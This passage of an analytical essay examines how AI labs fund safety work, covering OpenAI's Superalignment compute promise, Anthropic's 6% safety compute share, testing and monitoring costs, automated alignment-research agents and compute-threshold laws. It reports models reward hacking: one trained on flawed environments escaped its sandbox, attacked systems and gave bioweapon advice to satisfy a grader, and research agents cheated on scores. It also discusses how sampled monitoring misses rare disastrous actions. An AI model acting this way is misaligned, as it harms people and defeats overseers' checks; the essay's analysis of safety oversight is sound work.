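OpenAI didn't say how it would spread the promised compute over the four years, and what it had secured by July 2023 soon became a small part of its total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute grows about threefold a year. If its capacity grew at that rate, a fixed fifth of the 2023 amount would be about 7% of the total after one year and 2% after two, so OpenAI could have kept its promise while safety's share of compute fell sharply.

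By most accounts, OpenAI did not keep its promise. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never gave it anything near the promised 20%. Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike's public complaint supports their account. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about half of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety had left. His estimate does not cover OpenAI's other safety staff.

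This happened before R1, when investors were eager to fund OpenAI. The team seems to have received too little compute because other parts of the company wanted the same scarce chips. A lab can evidently leave safety research short of compute even when it has plenty of money.

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic found that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The share was 12% for research that AI agents carried out. Agents may do more of the small experiments common in safety research, while a few enormous training runs take up much of the remaining compute.

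Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If the July week was typical and the two categories match, safety research received roughly $360 million of compute in those six months, equal to 4% of Anthropic's whole compute bill and about 2% of its revenue. The 4% share is close to the 5% of compute that Gan assumed for racing labs in his model.

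Safety's share of Anthropic's compute depends heavily on how the company classifies projects that serve both safety and capability. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that Anthropic considers its figures conservative, because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced both equally. If 6 units of compute out of 100 went to pure safety research, 10 to mixed projects and 84 to pure capability research, safety's share would be 6% under Anthropic's rule, 11% if half of each mixed project counted as safety, and 16% if all of it did. Anthropic hasn't published how much compute goes to mixed projects.

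Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose an even stricter rule that counts any work with a positive effect on capability as capability work. They want to stop labs from hiding capability research under a safety label, which matters if governments or labs agree to limit that research. They also list compute for classifiers, smaller models that check customers' requests for misuse, separately. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, so it presumably excludes such safeguards, which could be expensive at a lab with many customers.

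One week is also a short sample, and a large training run in that week would have lowered safety's share. Moonshot released Kimi K3 during the same week, far too late to affect Anthropic's research plans, so the figure can't be used to judge the effect of that shock. Anthropic says it will publish such measurements regularly, and a series covering several price cuts would be much more informative.

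Anthropic chose compute as a metric partly because outsiders can check it. The company considers compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its systems and data, and expects them to monitor these measurements, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

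Dean and Larsen describe an audit in which a lab would log the chip-hours, user, code and data behind each job, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. The lab would also describe about 30 projects chosen at random from those it had not counted as capability research, and an outside auditor would check the results. A lab could still cheat by mislabelling jobs or using compute outside the system. Dean and Larsen think that with additional safeguards, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if a lab tried to deceive them. That may be accurate enough to verify a big cut in capability research. But if they mean 6% of all compute, the error is larger than Anthropic's entire safety share as estimated above, so the audit could miss a halving of safety research.

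### Why compute, staff and papers give different answers

Safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, as Anthropic pointed out when it published its figure. A training run can use tens of thousands of chips and relatively few people. Someone who reads a model's transcripts for signs of deception may work for weeks and use very little compute. A lab could therefore devote 15% of its researchers but 6% of its research compute to safety.

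Safety's share of compute can also change while the amount of safety research stays the same. If a lab uses 6 units of research compute for safety and 94 for capability, safety's share is 6%. Doubling the capability compute would lower that share to about 3%, while pausing a capability training run that uses 40 units would raise it to 10%. Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after the July incidents, so safety's share of its compute may have risen in August without any additional safety research.

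Papers are the easiest measure of safety work to count and probably the least reliable. For *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, then had a language model judge from the titles which were about safety. The share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from around 2023.

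Readers pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate alignment site, which Finke had not searched, and that labs rarely publish research that would help rivals build better models. Suppose two labs each complete 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects and publish all the safety work. If one publishes 60 of its capability projects and the other only 5, safety makes up 25% of the first lab's papers and 80% of the second's. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to chatbots, which also lowers safety's share of its papers. Finke warned that his measure might have little to do with actual safety effort.

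A sudden change in secrecy would also distort the trend. If competition from followers such as DeepSeek makes a lab more protective of its methods, the lab may publish less capability research. Safety would then appear to take a larger share of its research just as competition gets harder.

### The engineers Anthropic moved to security

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. This effort took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning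 to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

The transfer was therefore temporary, and not all of it was safety work, since reliability also means keeping the service running for customers. Assuming each engineer costs $500,000 a year, three months of their time would cost about $19 million, a twentieth of the compute estimate above. Anthropic probably lost more from the features it didn't build during those months.

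Anthropic said it undertook the effort because its Mythos model had become a target for well-resourced attackers, its staff were using far more autonomous agents, and its infrastructure was growing quickly. The transfer came before the July incidents and the summer's price cuts, so neither can explain it.

In a related problem that spring, staff time rather than compute limited Anthropic's safety work. The company was building reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, faster than it could check them for flaws, because people had to judge each one that the automated checks flagged. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

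To test how much such flaws matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations. Checking environments is therefore valuable safety work, but it also produces more capable models, because a model learns little from a broken task. Under Anthropic's counting rule, the compute for it could easily count as capability research.

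### What Anthropic tells its investors

In a draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September, Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between compute, expensive AI researchers and safety (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). It described the returns on safety investment as unclear and did not disclose how much it spends on safety. It also said that new models drive its revenue and that staying at the frontier requires a continuous series of overlapping releases. If so, a safety test that delays a release can cost far more in lost sales than in chips or salaries.

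In the public version, Anthropic also warns that new models could develop so quickly that it might not have enough time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company had already had this problem on a small scale with its reinforcement learning environments. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's admission that it may discover some capabilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense". The possible expense gives investors a reason to want careful testing.

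These warnings are weak evidence of how Anthropic will behave. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic's decision to delay a training run by a month to improve its security is stronger evidence because the company lost time. But better security also protected Anthropic's most valuable property from theft, so a company with no interest in safety might have done the same.

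David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that investors would be paying for a race towards more independent AI even though Anthropic admits that safety may not keep up. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* points to a paradox in Anthropic's argument that making AI safer requires making it more powerful. The argument is partly right, because researchers need a strong model to study dangers that appear only in strong models. But it could also justify almost any capability project as a contribution to safety, so a separate count of safety compute is even more useful.

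Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, has criticised Anthropic for its huge compute deals, its spending on faster AI research and its decision to drop the pledge to pause. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz says Amodei replied by listing sacrifices such as delaying the Mythos model, filtering biological content aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced some of them. Lost sales of this kind wouldn't appear in a safety budget or in safety's share of compute. A lab can therefore do more for safety than its spending suggests, but outsiders have to rely on the lab's own account of how much it gave up.

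### Who could order a cut

Shareholders would find it hard to force Anthropic to spend less on safety. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold a special share that gives them 50.1% of the votes on other matters that go to shareholders.

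All other shareholders together therefore have 49.9% of those votes, however many shares they buy. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*, the $26 billion of stock that suppliers bought alongside the listing consists of Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them.

This structure protects the people who run Anthropic from impatient investors, but it doesn't set a minimum for safety spending. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust seems to serve good corporate governance more than AI safety. So the protection for safety work depends mostly on what the founders want. Investors can still pressure the founders without voting, because if enough shareholders sell, Anthropic will have to give up more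 of the company to raise its next $10 billion.

### Would a lab short of money cut safety first?

One prediction is that a lab under financial pressure would cut safety research, which brings in no direct revenue and whose returns Anthropic itself calls unclear. The savings could also be tempting. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If the shares in the earlier estimate still applied, about $400 million of that went to safety research, or roughly 70% of the quarter's $567 million operating loss. Contracts would prevent the lab from saving all of that money at once, but it could use the chips to serve customers. The Superalignment team's experience supports this prediction, since OpenAI's safety researchers reportedly lost the competition for chips even when the company was doing well.

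The opposite prediction is that a lab would protect safety work because an accident would cost it more. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists the possible consequences for investors: legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and a loss of trust among business customers. Insurers could also charge more to labs with poor safeguards. An accident would be especially damaging to Anthropic because safety is central to its brand, and it told investors it believes the market will reward reliable and secure AI.

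Both predictions follow from a simple comparison. To a lab that cares only about profit, a safety measure is worth

*reduction in the chance of an accident × the part of the loss that the lab would bear*

Suppose a set of tests costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a serious accident from 3% to 2%. The accident would cost the lab $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The tests are worth $20 million to the lab, so it runs them. If a price war shrinks the lab's business until the accident would cost it only $900 million, the tests are worth only $9 million to the lab, and it drops them. They would still have saved other people an expected $200 million. A liability rule that made the lab pay half of the outside losses would raise the tests' value to the lab to $109 million.

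A lab that badly needs cash may also drop safety tests that are worth more than they cost, because it pays for the tests now and the accidents they might prevent could happen years later or not at all.

Customers notice stolen data and agents that exceed their instructions, so a lab has commercial reasons to keep paying for security and reliability. They are much less likely to notice cuts to interpretability research or research on controlling future models, so that work would be more vulnerable. Anthropic's transfer of engineers and OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team fit this pattern, although the two companies may simply have different priorities.

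Neither lab made those choices during a real funding squeeze, and Anthropic was not in one in the autumn of 2026 either. It had ample cash even before its share sale, and its annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October to about $81 billion. When it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, Anthropic promoted their lower cost and higher speed and said it had developed new evaluation and monitoring tools before the launch. It had enough money to fund both the efficiency improvements and the safety tools. If money ran short, Anthropic could move compute from interpretability to pre-release tests without changing its 6% figure, which combines the two.

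## How efficiency changes the cost of safety work and the legal duties attached to it

Cheaper inference lowers the cost of any safety work that consists mainly of running models. In automated testing, a program gives a model thousands of questions or simulated jobs, and often a second model grades the results. Classifiers check customers' requests for misuse, and other models read records of what agents did and flag suspicious behaviour. The cost of each is roughly

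*number of checks × tokens per check × cost per token*

A lab pays its own inference cost for these tokens, while an outside tester without free access pays the token price. A price war can therefore make testing cheaper for outsiders without saving the lab anything.

Other safety work depends on people or on time. A biologist who spends a week trying to get weapons advice out of a model charges the same whatever tokens cost. Researchers studying whether a model helps novices in a laboratory have to recruit volunteers and wait for them to finish. Some failures come to light only after release. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* acknowledges that the company's pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it later found. Anthropic has since added tests of this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved by attacking only the permitted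 targets. It can now repeat that exercise cheaply, but it could not have learned which test to write from cheaper tokens alone.

Suppose a lab spends $10 million on testing a new model, $6 million of it on inference and $4 million on experts. If inference gets ten times cheaper, the total falls to $4.6 million, so testing gets only about 2.2 times cheaper. Expert work also limits how much time the lab saves. If automated tests take 10 days and an expert study then takes 30, running the automated tests ten times as fast shortens the wait from 40 days to 31.

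Cheap runs are most useful for finding rare failures. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of runs, a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs about 3/*p* runs. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs, that means about 30,000 runs, which cost $30,000 at $1 each. If the cost falls to 10 cents per run, the tester can save $27,000, or spend the same $30,000 to look for failures that happen once in 100,000 runs. A model that handles ten million tasks a day would still produce about 100 of those failures daily.

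### Why testing the newest models gets more expensive

Labs have to test their newest models, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on a benchmark has been rising three- to 18-fold a year. If that continues, a set of tests that costs $10,000 today would cost between $90,000 and $3.2 million on the best model in two years.

These growth rates are uncertain because each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models. The benchmarks also cover science, maths and programming, not dangerous capabilities. The paper leaves out the newer tests of long agentic tasks, which it describes as becoming prohibitively expensive. Tests of whether a model can hack a network by itself are more like those than like the benchmarks, so the cost of safety tests may have grown faster than these rates.

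Across all the models in the study, including those that set no record, the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose. A single run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, cost thousands of dollars for some models. Epoch AI repeats some benchmarks 8 to 16 times per model to get a reliable score, so a benchmark that costs $2,000 per run can cost $16,000 to $32,000 in total.

A frontier lab can easily afford these tests. Even the $3.2 million set would cost about 0.03% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. A university group may not be able to pay for it, particularly if it wants to compare several models. Gundlach and colleagues note that frontier testing has partly moved to private firms such as Artificial Analysis, which publish only some of their data. Rising test costs are therefore more likely to reduce outside checks on labs than the labs'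 own testing. The paper recommends that evaluators publish what each test cost.

### When reviews get cheaper and tasks multiply

Monitoring has to keep up with use, and use may grow faster than the cost of a review falls. Suppose a lab has a model review every task its agents carry out, and the cost of a review falls tenfold while customers give the agents 30 times as many tasks. The lab also passes one task in 10,000 to an employee, whose time costs $50 per case.

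| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per month | 1 million | 30 million |
| Cost of one automated review | 2 cents | 0.2 cents |
| **All automated reviews** | **$20,000** | **$60,000** |
| Cases for employees | 100 | 3,000 |
| **Employees' time** | **$5,000** | **$150,000** |
| **Total** | **$25,000** | **$210,000** |

The bill for automated reviews triples (30 / 10 = 3). If the price of a task also fell tenfold, this growth in use would imply a price elasticity of about 1.5, within the range of most estimates for 2026.

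The lab's revenue would then triple too, so automated review would take the same share of it as before. Likewise, OpenAI's monitoring would still add roughly 20% to inference compute if the monitor and the monitored model became cheaper to run at the same rate.

The cost of employees' time grows thirtyfold, and its share of the total rises from a fifth to about 70%. To keep that cost at $5,000, the lab would have to send employees only one task in 300,000. That is safe if the automated reviewer has become much better at recognising false alarms, but dangerous if the lab has only raised the level of suspicion needed before an employee looks at a task.

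The lab could also keep its automated bill at $20,000 by reviewing a random third of the tasks. If an agent misbehaves in ten separate tasks, and the reviewer detects any misbehaviour in the tasks it reviews, the lab still has a 98% chance of catching at least one instance, but it has only a one-in-three chance of catching a single disastrous action. Sampling therefore works well for measuring repeated misbehaviour but poorly for preventing rare accidents. Running a cheap check on every task, then an expensive review of the suspicious ones, partly avoids this problem.

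### Agents that do alignment research

Cheaper inference could also lower the cost of safety research, if models can do the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether they can, using agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 at Anthropic. The agents tried to correct ten faults in small open-weight models, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and vulnerability to jailbreaks.

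Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agent then tried again, using what the other agents had learned. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

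The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

*gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)*

A model that went from 60% to 90% would have closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share closed across three to five tests, which is zero unless the model improves on every test.

The best methods reduced all ten faults and worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each of the seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

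The comparison favours the agents because they could test an idea, see the score and improve it, while the people submitted an idea once and never saw a result. Chen and colleagues therefore say it isn't a direct comparison. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents should search for promising methods, while people choose the tests and refine those methods.

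They put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour in inference and the cost of a researcher at $150 an hour. The saving depends on which costs are included. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960. Training 150 models for half an hour each takes 75 chip-hours, or $375 at the $5 an hour that SpaceX was asking for the same type of chip. A full search costs about $1,300 before evaluation, slightly more than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, but it produces 150 tested methods instead of one untested idea. If inference became ten times cheaper, the search would still cost about $470, because training would take as many chip-hours as before.

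In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised that model's score to 65% on simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This experiment is closer to what a lab would need, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the same ten faults.

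Researchers already know how to measure all ten faults. The study doesn't show that agents could discover an unknown danger or judge research that has no clear score. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempt to fix them would also take days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. That would resemble the capability-only breakthrough that raised risk in Jensen and colleagues' model.

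The agents need monitoring too. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, but the agents did little to hide it.

Two related projects had encouraging results earlier in 2026. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced faults such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes agents that outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. All of this work comes from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, so replication elsewhere would be valuable.

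### Laws that count training compute

Some legal safety duties apply only to models whose training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Before training starts, developers can estimate how many operations it will use, but they can't be sure what the model will be able to do until they have trained it.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as posing systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). Its developer must evaluate the model, attack it to find weaknesses, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and tampering (Arab48, 2026). Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a developer from these duties. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital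 Omnibus* (2026).

California's SB 53 uses a threshold ten times as high. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

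| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Additional test for the fullest duties | None | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same as California |
| Way to cover a model below the threshold | Capability test or designation | None | None |
| Updates to the definitions | Commission must amend thresholds when necessary | Yearly recommendations, due from January 2027 | Yearly report with any recommendations, from January 2028 |

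In both states, developers above the revenue limit must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a frontier model. Developers that meet only the compute test must publish a much simpler report. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures. So most of the work is writing and legal review, which cheaper inference barely affects.

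The fines are small for a large lab. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

### How an efficient model falls below a threshold

The formula for judging a release against the trend also shows when an equally capable model drops to a legal threshold. If the first model took *C* operations to train and the threshold is *T*, this happens after

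*months = 12 × ln(C / T) / ln(g)*

where the compute needed falls *g*-fold a year. With Epoch AI's estimates of threefold and sixfold, this gives:

| Compute for the first model | Threshold | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ operations | EU, 10²⁵ | 18 months | 11 months |
| 3 × 10²⁶ operations | California and New York, 10²⁶ | 12 months | 7 months |
| 3 × 10²⁶ operations | EU, 10²⁵ | 37 months | 23 months |

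In the second row, the first developer has to publish a report on its model. Another developer that matches that model a little over a year later may not have to publish anything, even though its model could do the same harm.

Something like this may already have happened with Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the training compute. If Epoch AI's rough estimates are right, GPT-5 is well above the EU threshold, K2.5 is below it, and neither reaches the American one.

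A model's design can also determine whether its training compute exceeds the EU threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, used a third of the threshold amount. A dense model of the same size, trained on the same text, would have used about six times the threshold, though it would probably have performed somewhat better.

Distillation creates another gap in these laws. The definitions in California and New York count the compute from any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that a developer adds to an earlier model, but they don't mention the compute used to train a separate, stronger model whose outputs the developer copied. New York's original act did cover models derived from a larger one with similar capabilities if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. That limit was still well above the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1's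 final stages.

The law still covers the strongest models as efficiency improves, because leading labs tend to spend their savings on more capable models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the EU threshold in the following months. A fixed threshold can therefore cover a growing number of ordinary models while missing a few efficient ones that are just as capable.

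### Other ways to decide who is covered

A company can't escape a revenue test by training more efficiently, but California and New York apply theirs in addition to the compute test. To be covered, a developer must have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the duty to publish risk assessments applies only to such models. A lab with billions in revenue could therefore release a very capable model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations without publishing a risk assessment.

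Revenue can also fall when AI gets cheaper. If a developer earns $600 million and a price war cuts its prices by 20% while usage stays the same, its revenue drops to $480 million and it loses its "large" status the following year. Moonshot, with a reported $300 million in annual recurring revenue when it released Kimi K3, would have been below the limit however capable its model was. The tests count the revenue of affiliated companies, so a big company can't avoid them by putting its lab in a small subsidiary.

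MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes New York's original rule, which covered a model only if it exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute costs. Models can fall outside this rule more easily than a rule based on operations alone, because cheaper chips lower the cost of a training run even when the number of operations stays the same.

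Capability tests measure danger more directly than training compute does. The EU can class a model as posing systemic risk based on benchmarks and other technical evaluations, however little compute it took to train. OpenAI's framework also classifies models by capability, which is why the cheap GPT-6.1 Terra kept the protections built for Astra. But somebody has to run good tests on every model that might qualify, and a developer may not learn which duties apply until it has finished training.

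The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its 60-expert scientific panel. This would let it cover a model such as K2.5 without changing the rules for everyone else. But if the developer has already published the weights, designation can't remove them from circulation, so it would be more useful for the developer's next model.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect better algorithms and hardware. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. After the July 2026 amendments, the law still set the threshold at 10²⁵. In California and New York, officials can only recommend changes to the definitions, which the legislature would then have to pass.

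It is unclear whether the thresholds should rise or fall. To keep covering the same capability while efficiency improves threefold a year, the EU would have to lower its threshold to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two, which would soon bring in many small developers. To cover only the most advanced models, it would have to raise the threshold as the leading labs buy more compute. California's legislature chose to focus on the frontier and spare smaller companies, but it acknowledged in SB 53 that less advanced models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.
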